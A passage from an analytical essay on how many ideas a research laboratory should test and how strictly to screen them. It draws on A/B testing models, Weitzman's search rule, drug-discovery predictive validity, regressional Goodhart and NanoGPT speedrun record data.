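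Lean testing lowers the threshold for testing an idea, but the threshold for adopting one can still be high. Azevedo and colleagues show how the adoption threshold depends on the cost of putting an idea into use. They express this threshold as a t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

| Cost of adopting an idea, as a loss of quality | Lowest t-statistic that justifies adoption |
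|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 |

If adoption costs nothing, the company should accept weak evidence, because it loses little when it is wrong. But even a very small cost raises the threshold for adoption above 1.645, the usual cutoff for statistical significance in a test for improvement. With a heavy tail, most ideas have almost no effect, so a modest positive result is probably luck, while a very large one is probably real because enormous effects are more common than enormous errors. The threshold therefore rises slowly after its first jump, by about 50% when the cost increases fivefold.

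The laboratory in the earlier examples faces a similar choice. A surprisingly good result from a small test is a reason to run a larger one, while a slightly good result may be worth very little. Trying the idea at all matters most, since the laboratory can't get a surprising result from an idea it rejected without testing.

### Many tests can pay even when the tail is thin

Under the model's assumptions, a heavy tail is enough to favour lean testing, but it isn't necessary. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) applied the same model to Netflix. They fitted bell curves, which have thin tails, to the effects of past ideas in three groups of experiments. For one group, they calculated the best way to divide 250 million users among tests. Current tests used several million users each, and the best plan had several orders of magnitude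 more tests than Netflix was running.

The firm with 1,000 business units shows how this can happen. The formula in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* gives the expected gain from one test of any size. If the firm has plenty of ideas and puts each unit in only one test, the total expected gains are as follows.

| Units per test | Ideas tested | Total expected gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|
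| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 25 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.2% |

Testing 25 ideas instead of one raises the total almost ninefold, because a test on 1,000 units is far more precise than the firm needs. Increasing the number from 25 to 200 loses more than nine tenths of the gain, because tests on 5 units are too noisy to overcome the expectation that an idea is harmful. A heavy tail would prevent this loss. A firm with thin-tailed ideas can still gain from smaller tests, but it has to know how small they can get before the gain starts to fall.

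Sudijono and colleagues also found that Netflix's standard for adoption was too strict if adoption costs nothing. Many companies adopt a change only if its p-value is below 0.05, which means a change with no effect would do this well by luck less than 5% of the time. For the experiments they studied, the best threshold was closer to 0.5. In a simulation, the 0.05 threshold lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gains. For 0.05 to be the best threshold, each adoption would have to cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers, or the company would have to dislike losses about 60 times as much as it likes gains.

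These figures describe a nearly ideal case, in which extra ideas are as good as the current ones and extra tests cost little. Sudijono and colleagues also tried several fixed costs per test, which lowered the best number of tests, but it was still at least several times what Netflix was running. They acknowledge that a company that tests ten times as many ideas may have to use worse ones, but they didn't model this. They also didn't count the harm if engineers build on an idea that only seemed to succeed. They suggest requiring stronger evidence to invest further in an idea than to adopt it.

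The study also leaves it uncertain whether Netflix's ideas have a thin tail, because it fits a bell curve to past results without reporting whether a heavier-tailed distribution would fit better. It does show that lean testing can be worthwhile when the tail is thin.

### When only one idea can be used

The model adds up the gains from all the ideas a company adopts. But some ideas exclude one another, just as a laboratory usually picks one optimizer for a given set of parameters. When the company wants only the best idea, noise does more harm, because the candidate with the highest estimate among many may simply have had the luckiest test, a problem called the winner's curse. In simulations by Sudijono and colleagues, the best number of tests was much smaller in this case than when the company could adopt every good idea.

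If each test reveals an idea's value exactly, the winner's curse disappears and the case for testing many ideas becomes stronger again. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (2001), by Ely Dahan and Haim Mendelson, examines this problem for companies that test several product designs at once and launch the best. Each extra design costs the same to test but is less likely to beat the best of the others. The company should stop adding designs when the expected improvement from one more no longer covers the cost of testing it.

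The tail determines how quickly that happens. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the best of n ideas is worth about K × n^(1/α), where K sets the scale of the values. If each test costs c, the company wants to maximise K × n^(1/α) − cn. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n = (K/(αc))^(α/(α−1)).

When the tail is heavy, cheaper tests should lead to a much larger search. Halving the cost of a test multiplies the optimal number of tests by 2^(α/(α−1)), which is 2.8 at α = 3, 8 at α = 1.5 and 64 at α = 1.2. For an exponential tail, which is thinner than any of these, the best find grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so the optimal number only doubles.

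The A/B testing model has a threshold at 3 because its measurements are noisy and their precision improves only with the square root of the number of users. This calculation has no noise, so it has no such threshold, and a heavier tail makes a wider search more worthwhile.

A company that tests one idea at a time also has to choose the order. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a cost to open. The searcher can open as many as they like but keep only one prize. Weitzman showed that each box has a reservation price z, the value at which the searcher would be indifferent between keeping a sure prize of z and paying to open the box as well. It satisfies

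cost of opening = average of max(prize − z, 0).

The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

This rule favours uncertain options because only prizes above z count, so a bad outcome is no worse than a mediocre one. Suppose each test costs 1. A safe idea is equally likely to be worth 6 or 10, for an average of 8, while a long shot has a 5% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, for an average of 5. The safe idea has a reservation price of 8, because 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1. The long shot has a reservation price of 80, because 0.05 × (100 − 80) = 1. The laboratory should therefore test the long shot first, despite its lower average.

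In this example, the order matters less than whether the laboratory tests the long shot at all. The expected result after costs is 10.65 with Weitzman's rule, 10.60 if the laboratory tests the safe idea first and then the long shot, and only 7 if it ranks ideas by their average value and stops after the safe one. A screening committee that asks which idea will probably do best would make the mistake of skipping the long shot.

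Weitzman's argument assumes that the test shows what is in the box. If the laboratory's cheap test can't distinguish a success worth 100 from a failure, the laboratory pays for the test but learns nothing, and the long shot loses its advantage.

### Giving up early on a test

A company can look at test results as they arrive and abandon an idea that is doing badly, instead of fixing the size of every test in advance. *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-Rich Regime* (Schmit, Shah and Johari, 2019) studies companies that have more ideas than they can test and for which each observation is costly. An observation used on one idea is unavailable for another. The paper derives the best policy for this setting and a simpler rule that approximates it.

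Sudijono and colleagues describe a "paradox of power", in which high-powered tests can waste a lot of data when ideas are plentiful. A test's power is its chance of detecting an idea that works, and standard advice is to make tests large enough for high power, often 80%. In their model, the best policy is close to running a series of short, low-powered tests, because the goal is to make discoveries quickly rather than to judge each idea reliably.

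Suppose a full-length test detects 80% of working ideas and passes 5% of useless ones, which have no effect. If the company checks each test after a quarter of the data and stops it when the estimated effect is below zero, it ends half the tests of useless ideas early. If nearly all ideas are useless, the average test then needs only about 63% as much data. The chance of detecting a working idea falls from 80% to about 75%. The company can therefore run about 1.6 times as many tests and find about 1.5 times as many working ideas with the same data.

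This policy misses more of the working ideas it tests, but finds more working ideas in total. Counting misses among tested ideas is therefore a poor way to judge a screening process when many ideas are never tested. The saving would disappear if the company ran out of ideas, because it would then have enough data to finish every test. The saving would also shrink if good ideas tended to show poor early results, because an early check would reject them.

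### How approvals in series multiply misses

In many organisations, several people must approve an idea before it gets an expensive test. A researcher decides whether to propose it, a colleague reviews it, and a manager approves the compute. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared such hierarchies, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with "polyarchies", in which any one person's approval is enough.

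If three gates each pass 80% of working ideas and their decisions are independent, a working idea that needs all three approvals has only a 51% chance of getting through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any one approval is enough, 99.2% of working ideas get through, because an idea fails only when all three gates reject it. Requiring only one approval also lets through more useless ideas. If each gate passes 10% of them, 0.1% get through when all three approvals are required, compared with 27% when one is enough.

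The earlier example of a laboratory with a thousand ideas, 10 of which work, shows when each arrangement is better. The last two columns give the value of the working ideas that pass minus the effort of testing everything that passes, both measured in full tests. They exclude the effort of running the gates.

| Arrangement | Working ideas passed | Useless ideas passed | Net value if a success is worth 200 tests | Net value if a success is worth 5 tests |
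|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three gates must approve | 5.1 | 1 | 1,018 | 19 |
| One gate | 8 | 99 | 1,493 | −67 |
| Any one of three gates can approve | 9.9 | 268 | 1,706 | −229 |
| No gates | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | −950 |

When a success is worth 200 tests, requiring three approvals in series is barely better than testing everything, because the laboratory saves almost a thousand tests but gives up nearly half its successes. Letting any one reviewer approve an idea is the best of the four arrangements at that value, and it is better than requiring all three approvals whenever a success is worth more than about 57 tests. When a success is worth only 5 tests, requiring all three approvals in series is the only arrangement that doesn't produce a net loss.

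Real reviewers rarely judge independently. They may have read the same papers or looked at the same small experiment, so if one rejects an idea, the others probably will too. If they always agreed, three reviewers would pass the same ideas as one, whether the laboratory required one approval or three. Adding a second reviewer therefore protects against misses only if the two sometimes disagree and the second can approve an idea alone.

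## The case for stricter and more accurate tests

When few ideas work, a loose test can pass more bad ideas than good ones, even if it passes most of the good ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work, and its test passes 80% of the working ideas and 5% of the others. Then 16 ideas that work and 49 that don't will pass, so about three quarters of the apparent successes are false. If every idea that passes gets an expensive confirmation run, the laboratory does about four of these runs for each working idea it finds.

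Supporters of strict screening start from this arithmetic. They also argue that making a test more accurate usually helps more than adding candidates, and that a good idea is rarely lost for long because somebody else will find it.

### False positives when few ideas work

If b is the base rate, p the test's power and f its false-alarm rate, the share of false positives among the ideas that pass is

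f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + pb).

In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) applied this formula to companies that have published how often their ideas succeed. They set f at 2.5%, half the usual 5% threshold, because companies count only improvements as wins and half of the false alarms are apparent losses.

| Company | Ideas that work | False share of wins at 80% power | False share of wins at 20% power |
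|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 59% |

The success rates are rough, since companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. But they are low enough that a company running small tests should expect many of its apparent wins to be false.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, so the winner's curse can occur in a single test. A 2023 marketing study reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. With so few visits, the lift had to be about 50% or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 1%, the study could only miss it or overstate it by a factor of at least about 50.

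In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each and measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Experienced practitioners would have doubted the original claim anyway. At Airbnb search, 250 experiments over a year and a half raised the conversion rate by 6% in total, and the average successful one added 0.3%.

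*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of four popular design changes, including rounded buttons. All eight effects were much smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. The team chose changes with striking published claims, so these results don't show how often an ordinary A/B test win is false.

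False positives do the most damage when a laboratory can do only a few confirmation runs. Suppose it can test ten ideas, picked at random from the 65 that passed. It should find two or three that work. If it cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5% without collecting more data, the test's power falls from 80% to about 46%, and about 9 working ideas and 5 useless ones pass. Ten runs should then find six or seven that work, even though the stricter test rejects more than half of the working ideas.

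A strict threshold is also less likely to reject great ideas than modest ones. In this example, an idea with twice the usual effect would still pass the stricter test 99% of the time. If the most valuable ideas have the largest effects in small-scale tests, strict screening will mostly reject ideas that are only slightly useful.

### What a second test adds

An obvious solution is to retest the ideas that pass the first test before running them at full scale. Only 65 ideas need the second test, so it adds little to the total amount of testing, which the table counts in units of one original test.

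| Procedure | Working ideas left | Useless ideas left | False share | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 16 | 49 | 75% | 1,000 |
| Same test again for ideas that passed | 12.8 | 2.5 | 16% | 1,065 |
| Second test with twice the data | 15.5 | 2.5 | 14% | 1,130 |
| One test as strict as the two identical tests together | 12.8 | 2.5 | 16% | 1,620 |

Retesting the ideas that pass cuts the share of passing ideas that don't work from 75% to 16%, with 6.5% more testing. A single test could do the same, but it would need 62% more data on every idea, including hundreds that a smaller test could have ruled out. Doubling the size of the second test saves most of the working ideas that a repeat of the original size would reject.

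The false positives may be acceptable even without a second test. An idea that passes the first test has a 25% chance of working, so a full-scale run is worthwhile if a success is worth more than the cost of about four runs. The laboratory needs to be much stricter only if successes are worth less than that or if it can't pay for all the runs.

Some companies already confirm results in stages. Airbnb search set its significance threshold at 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10, according to Ron Kohavi's comment on "A/B Testing Intuition Busters". Kohavi and Chen propose a related procedure that extends only selected experiments. They report that it reduces false positives and increases power while adding little to the total running time.

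A second test helps only with errors that change from one test to the next. If an idea works in small networks but not in large ones, another small experiment will give the same misleading result. The website replications had a similar weakness. Even with millions of users, Kohavi and colleagues couldn't measure effects on revenue or purchases precisely enough, so they measured clicks and additions to the shopping cart instead. With more users, they could measure the click rate more precisely, but they still wouldn't know whether extra clicks lead to extra sales.

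### Accuracy against numbers

Drug companies have decades of experience with cheap tests that predict the final result poorly. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though the tools for finding drugs became far more efficient. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year.

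*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that the tests' predictive validity fell and cancelled out the gains in speed. In its model, each candidate drug has a test score and a true value. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures predictive validity. A candidate passes if its score is above one threshold and works if its true value is above another. Screening more candidates lets the company raise the threshold for passing and still pass the same number.

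They found that, over much of the range they studied, raising ρ by 0.1 does more to increase the share of passed candidates that work than screening ten times as many candidates does. Few drug researchers would notice a change of 0.1. The middle columns of the table apply their model to a case in which 1% of candidates work.

| Correlation ρ | Chance of working, best 1 in 1,000 | Chance of working, best 1 in 10,000 | Average value with a heavy tail, best 1 in 1,000 | Average value with a heavy tail, best 1 in 10,000 |
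|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 1.9× | 2.2× |
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 3.6× | 4.5× |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 11× | 18× |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 18× | 33× |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 68× | 170× |
| 0.9 | 93% | over 99% | 99× | 275× |

If the correlation between test scores and true value is 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates barely raises the chance of success. At a correlation of 0.4, it raises the chance from 14% to 21%, while improving the test to a correlation of 0.5 instead raises it to 23%.

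Several less accurate tests are a poor substitute for one accurate test. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which 10% of candidates work and each test passes the top 10%. With one test whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, a company screens 14 candidates for each working one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. A second test can even lower the share of passed candidates that work, if its scores closely follow those of the first test but not the true value.

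The history of antibiotics fits this account. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, reports that researchers in the 1930s had more success testing a few hundred compounds in living animals than later companies had testing about ten million against isolated molecular targets. But much else changed in those decades, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline came from worse tests.

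Early findings in drug research are often unreliable. *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies. The main findings held up in only six. A company that chooses its targets from such findings starts with weak evidence, no matter how many compounds it then screens.

### Whether a heavy tail changes the answer

Scannell and Bosley's main results assume a multivariate normal distribution, which has thin tails. They also tried other distributions, and the results were sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different in predictable ways. In a later article, Scannell and colleagues say the advantage of quality over quantity held across a wide range of conditions.

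However, the model's success rates count each candidate only as a success or a failure. A drug that is barely worth selling counts as much as one worth a hundred times more. Making the best candidates far more valuable, without changing how candidates rank, would leave every success rate the same but could change which strategy earns more.

The last two columns of the table show what happens if value is e^(2R), where R is the true value in the original model. This gives a log-normal distribution in which the top 1% of candidates hold about 37% of the total value. The figures compare the average value of a candidate that passes with that of one chosen at random. If t is the threshold for the test score, the ratio is

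(1 − Φ(t − 2ρ)) / (1 − Φ(t)),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x.

At a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates now raises the average value about as much as adding 0.1 to the correlation. At 0.8, screening ten times as many raises the average from 68 to 170 times the value of a random candidate, while adding 0.1 to the correlation raises it to only 99 times. At 0.1, adding 0.1 to the correlation is still much better than screening more candidates.

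The advantage of screening more candidates is even larger under a power law with a tail index of 1.2. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many nearly triples the average value, while increasing the correlation to 0.5 raises it by about 90%. A heavy tail therefore weakens the argument for a more accurate test when the test is already fairly good, but not when it is close to useless.

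A laboratory first has to know how accurate its test is. Scannell and colleagues point out that a drug company can rarely find out, because the candidates it rejects never reach patients. Even with complete records, it would need hundreds of candidates to tell with confidence whether the correlation between test results and patient outcomes is 0.5 or 0.7. A machine learning laboratory, by contrast, can run full tests on a random sample of the ideas it rejects.

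### How much accuracy to buy

Scannell and Bosley's comparison leaves out the resources needed to make a test more accurate. These are easy to calculate when a low correlation comes only from noise, because the laboratory can improve the test by collecting more data. The A/B testing problem with bell-curve priors covers this case. The correlation between a test's result and true quality is then the square root of θ, the weight on the result in the posterior mean. For the previous section's firm with 1,000 business units, the correlation is 0.47 for a test on 10 units, 0.73 for a test on 40, and 0.98 for a test on 890.

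Azevedo and colleagues derived an exact formula for the value of such a test. If s is the standard deviation of true quality, m is the average quality divided by s, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve, the expected gain is

f(n) = s × [√θ × φ(m/√θ) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/√θ)].

For this firm, each extra unit adds more than the one before until the test reaches 18 units, and after that each adds less. A very small test is therefore nearly worthless, but it could be well worth running if the tail index were below 3.

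Sudijono and colleagues proved that if the prior is a bell curve and the firm has enough users and ideas, it should choose the test size with the highest f(n)/n. In this example, that means the earlier plan of 25 tests on 40 units each, and the firm should keep that plan even if it thinks of another thousand ideas of the same quality. This is the clearest argument against testing everything, but it depends on the bell curve's thin tail.

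The same formula shows that a firm can also pay for too much accuracy. Azevedo and colleagues considered a firm with a single idea, for which a test on all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue. A standard power calculation for detecting a 2.5% improvement 80% of the time gives a sample size of 890 units. Expected profit is highest with 110 units, at 0.16% of revenue. With 890, the firm has an expected loss of about 0.5% of revenue, even if it makes the best possible decision after the test.

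### When the errors have heavy tails

These models assume that test errors follow a bell curve, so enormous errors almost never happen, but bugs in real tests can cause them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its donation box and measured a 15% fall in donations. The result seemed too large, and an outside statistician traced it to a fault in how the software assigned users or recorded the data. Kohavi and colleagues recommend applying Twyman's law, the rule that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong".

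Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out when the highest scores are mostly due to error. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. In the "regressional" version, choosing the ideas with the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Thomas and Kwa write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an independent error.

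If V and X both follow bell curves, a very high score usually combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error, because extremes of either are so rare. The average value of the top scorers therefore keeps rising as the laboratory becomes more selective. If both have heavy enough tails, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from whichever has the heavier tail.

Suppose the chance that V exceeds x is x^(−α) and the chance that X exceeds x is x^(−β). For high scores, the share that comes from true value is roughly

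x^(−α) / (x^(−α) + x^(−β)).

| Tail index of value, α | Tail index of error, β | Real share of scores above 10 | Real share of scores above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 97% | 99.9% |

In the first row, a score above 100 is even less trustworthy than one above 10. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel, proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of the top scorers falls back to that of randomly chosen ideas as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

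Lean testing is therefore risky unless the errors have lighter tails than the values, even if the values are heavy-tailed. A laboratory that runs thousands of small tests and pursues only the ideas that score highest could end up with a list of results caused by bugs.

The assumption that errors are independent of value is also doubtful, as several commenters on the post pointed out. In one counterexample from the discussion, values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ideas within 1 of the average have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the test measures all other ideas perfectly. The highest scores then come mostly from lucky errors on ordinary ideas, whose true values are at most 1 above the average. The test fails at the top of the ranking even though no error has a heavy tail.

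It is less clear how often heavy-tailed errors occur in practice. Kwa's *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that the measured errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were consistent with light tails. Errors in training experiments may have heavy tails, because a mistake such as letting test questions into the training data can produce a huge false gain.

Repeating a test works well against large random errors. In the first row of the table, only 3% of the ideas that score above 10 are real. If the laboratory repeats those tests and the new errors are independent, about half of the ideas that again score above 10 are real, and a third test raises the share to about 97%. A bug will affect every repeat, so someone should also check the code or rewrite it from scratch.

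Ignoring extreme results would be a worse mistake. An alarm at Bing once flagged a change to its advertisements because revenue had risen suspiciously fast. Such alarms usually mean a bug, but this change had really raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States. It was Bing's best idea for increasing revenue until then, and nobody had recognised its value before the test.

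### When a missed idea comes back

Strict screening would also be safer if other people soon found the good ideas that a laboratory rejected. The cost of a miss would then be

value per year × years of delay,

instead of the idea's whole value. Suppose an idea is worth 20 full tests a year. If another group publishes it after three months, rejecting it costs 5 tests. If nobody finds it for ten years, rejecting it costs 200. These are the two values from the earlier examples, in which a success worth 5 tests justified strict screening and one worth 200 justified loose screening.

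Residual connections are a good example of a short delay. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published highway networks in May 2015, and Kaiming He and colleagues published residual networks that December. If either team had abandoned its idea, the field would still have had a way to carry information around layers. But the designs weren't equally useful. As He and colleagues pointed out, nobody had shown that highway networks became more accurate with more than 100 layers. Without residual networks, researchers might have taken much longer to discover that they could leave out the gates used in highway networks.

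Mixture-of-experts took much longer to become standard. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 1991, using a gate to divide work among several small networks. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it in language models with up to 137 billion parameters, and it became common in leading models only in the 2020s. If the gain grows with compute, as some studies suggest, the method would have helped little on the computers of 1991, and the field would have missed less than 30 years of benefits. The idea was also public throughout, so nobody had to rediscover it.

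Conference reviewers have rejected several papers that later became famous. The first paper on word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, did not get into the main programme of a 2013 conference. Reviewers for another leading conference turned down the best-known paper on distillation in 2014. Both ideas spread anyway because the researchers released their work in other ways.

These rejections are weak evidence of how much harm screening does inside a laboratory. The researchers had already run their experiments, so the reviewers could delay recognition but couldn't prevent the discovery. If a laboratory rejects an untested proposal, the experiment may never be run or written up.

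The known cases also make delays look shorter than they are, because nobody can list the rejected ideas that never came back. Suppose half of all rejected ideas come back after a year and the other half never do. Anyone who studied only the ideas that came back would conclude that a miss delays an idea by one year.

How long an idea stays lost depends on how many other groups could find it. If each would take five years on average and they work independently, ten groups will find it in about six months, two groups in two and a half years, and one group in five years. For an idea worth 20 tests a year, the expected loss from missing it is 10 tests with ten other groups, 50 with two, and 100 with one. Later ideas that depend on the missing one will also be delayed, which adds to the loss.

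Secrecy lengthens the wait for another group to rediscover and publish a rejected idea. If only half of the groups publish what they find, the expected wait doubles. An idea that builds on a laboratory's unpublished results may be impossible for anyone else to discover, so a laboratory that works in secret has less reason to expect others to rediscover the ideas it rejects.

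## How heavy the tail is in records of machine learning experiments

The strongest argument for lean testing holds only if the tail index is below 3. Azevedo and colleagues estimated an index of about 1.15 for Bing's main measure, but changes to how a neural network trains may be more or less unequal in value than changes to a search engine. Public records of machine learning experiments are shorter and less complete than Bing's. The tail index estimated from them also depends on whether an idea's value is defined as its compute-equivalent gain or the logarithm of that gain.

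### Multipliers and log gains

Suppose that compute-equivalent gains M follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, so that

P(M > m) = m^(−α).

The log gain is L = ln M, and L exceeds l exactly when M exceeds e^l. Therefore

P(L > l) = P(M > e^l) = e^(−αl).

This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α, and an exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed, however small α is. Its top fraction p lies above −ln(p)/α, by an average of 1/α, so

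share of the top fraction p = p(1 − ln p).

The top 1% of ideas then account for 5.6% of the total log gain, whatever the value of α. If α is 1.2 and we add up the multipliers instead of their logs, the same 1% account for 46% of the total.

Claiming that log gains have a heavy tail would be much bolder. If log gains followed a power law with an index of 1.5, a gain of 10,000× would be only eight times rarer than a gain of 10×, because its logarithm is four times as large. Such a law could hold only over a limited range.

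The right unit depends on what the laboratory gets from a gain. The last column of the table assumes progress of 4× a year, which is Amodei's guess.

| Gain | Compute saved at the same performance | Extra effective compute on the same budget | Lead over rivals who improve 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 17% | 0.2 budgets | 7 weeks |
| 2× | 50% | 1 budget | 6 months |
| 10× | 90% | 9 budgets | 20 months |
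| 100× | 99% | 99 budgets | 40 months |

A laboratory that only wants to reach a fixed level of performance more cheaply can't save more than its whole budget, so a 100× idea, which saves 99%, is only slightly better than a 10× idea, which saves 90%. If the laboratory keeps its budget and values effective compute in proportion, an idea's value is proportional to its multiplier, and the values are as heavy-tailed as the multipliers. For a laboratory that cares about its lead in time, log gains are the better measure.

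Model quality grows more like the logarithm of an efficiency gain than in proportion to it. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the Modern Transformer, a tenfold gain removes 19% of the loss that training can remove, and a hundredfold gain removes 35%. Revenue could be more unequal than quality, though, if customers pay far more for the best model than for the second best.

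Log gains also fit the A/B testing model better because they can be added, while multipliers fit the problem of choosing one winner from many candidates.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to be the fastest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the records and the rules. Contributors may change almost anything except the stream of training text. Unless a change only speeds up the software, they must run the new version enough times to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that its average loss meets the target.

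According to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The first record is the baseline, so the other 76 are improvements. The contest measures time rather than operations, but Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the saving came from using fewer operations.

Each record's log gain is the logarithm of the old time divided by the new one. Record 5 cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, so its log gain is ln(22.3/15.2) = 0.383. The total log gain is ln(45/1.43) = 3.449, so record 5 accounts for 11.1% of it.

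| Record | What changed | Minutes before and after | Log gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Padded embeddings, activation function, starting values, normalization inside attention | 22.3 → 15.2 | 0.383 | 11.1% |
| 2 | Learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 0.360 | 10.4% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with a much longer context | 7.2 → 5.03 | 0.359 | 10.4% |
| 9 | Extra skip connections, momentum warmup, a cap on output scores | 10.8 → 8.2 | 0.275 | 8.0% |
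| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 0.232 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | 0.149 | 4.3% |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 24.9 → 22.3 | 0.110 | 3.2% |
| 15 | Rearranged value embeddings, faster code | 4.41 → 3.95 | 0.110 | 3.2% |
| 8 | Separate input and output embeddings | 12.0 → 10.8 | 0.105 | 3.1% |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 0.088 | 2.5% |

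The top five records account for 47% of the total log gain, and the top ten account for 63%. These figures depend on the assumption that none of records 42 to 77 gained more than 9%. The assumption is fairly safe, because those 36 records gained only 1.64× combined. Also, when record 62 gained 5.6%, another contributor called a 5% improvement big for that stage.

Records don't correspond exactly to ideas. Record 5 combined four changes, record 2 combined two, and record 9 at least three. If the changes within each of these records contributed equally, the five largest single changes would account for about 32% of the total instead of 47%. Grouping records that share an idea can raise the concentration. Records 3, 4 and 6 all concern Muon and together account for 14%, more than any single record. Record 7 is hardly an idea, since the contributor only upgraded the software library.

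### A tail that comes from pooling

If the log gains followed a single exponential distribution, the expected share of the k largest of n gains would be

k(1 + H_n − H_k)/n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

If the log gains followed an exponential distribution, the top five of 76 would account for 24% of the total. Their actual share is about twice that, so the tail looks heavier than exponential when the records are pooled, but not when they are split by date.

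| Records | Total gain | Average gain per record | Share of the top five | Expected share if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–21 (to January 2025) | 15.3× | 14.6% | 59% | 58% |
| 22–41 (May to October 2025) | 1.29× | 1.3% | 54% | 58% |
| All 76 improvements | 31.5× | 4.6% | 47% | 24% |

Within each of the first two periods, the gains are about as unequal as draws from an exponential distribution. The whole record looks more unequal because it combines a period of large gains with a longer period of small ones. The average gain fell about tenfold after January 2025 and then stopped falling. It was 1.4% for records 42 to 77.

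The result is similar when the ideas within each record are counted separately. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 ideas from the middle of 2025, with rough estimates of the time each one saved, from 0.5 to 4 seconds. The five largest account for 57% of the combined 28 seconds, compared with about 66% under an exponential distribution. Ideas and records correspond only loosely in this list. One set of code changes contributed to three ideas, and another idea was spread over four sets.

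Fitting a tail index directly would have been misleading here. The usual estimate of the index, α, is k divided by the sum of ln(x/cut-off) over the k largest values x, where the cut-off is the next largest value. For the ten largest log gains in the speedrun, this gives an α of 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.4, which is similar to the figure for Bing. But all ten come from the first 20 improvements, and 20 draws from an exponential distribution would typically give much the same figure, because a cut-off in the middle of such a small sample is too low to isolate the tail.

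The speedrun doesn't look heavy-tailed in multipliers either. If log gains are exponential, α for the multipliers is 1 divided by the average log gain. That makes α 7.3 (standard error 1.6) for the first 20 improvements and far higher for the later ones.

An index of 7.3 can't describe the whole field, because it would make a gain of 7.9×, the Modern Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM in small models, a one-in-four-million event. The advantage is much less surprising if the Transformer counts as three separate ideas, since each would then need a gain of only about 2×, a one-in-160 event. The other explanation is that the speedrun draws on a narrower range of ideas than the field does. Amodei's account of what laboratories find also suggests a heavier tail. If a company finds six 2× gains for every 10× gain, α for multipliers is only about 1.2.

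### Two readings of the speedrun

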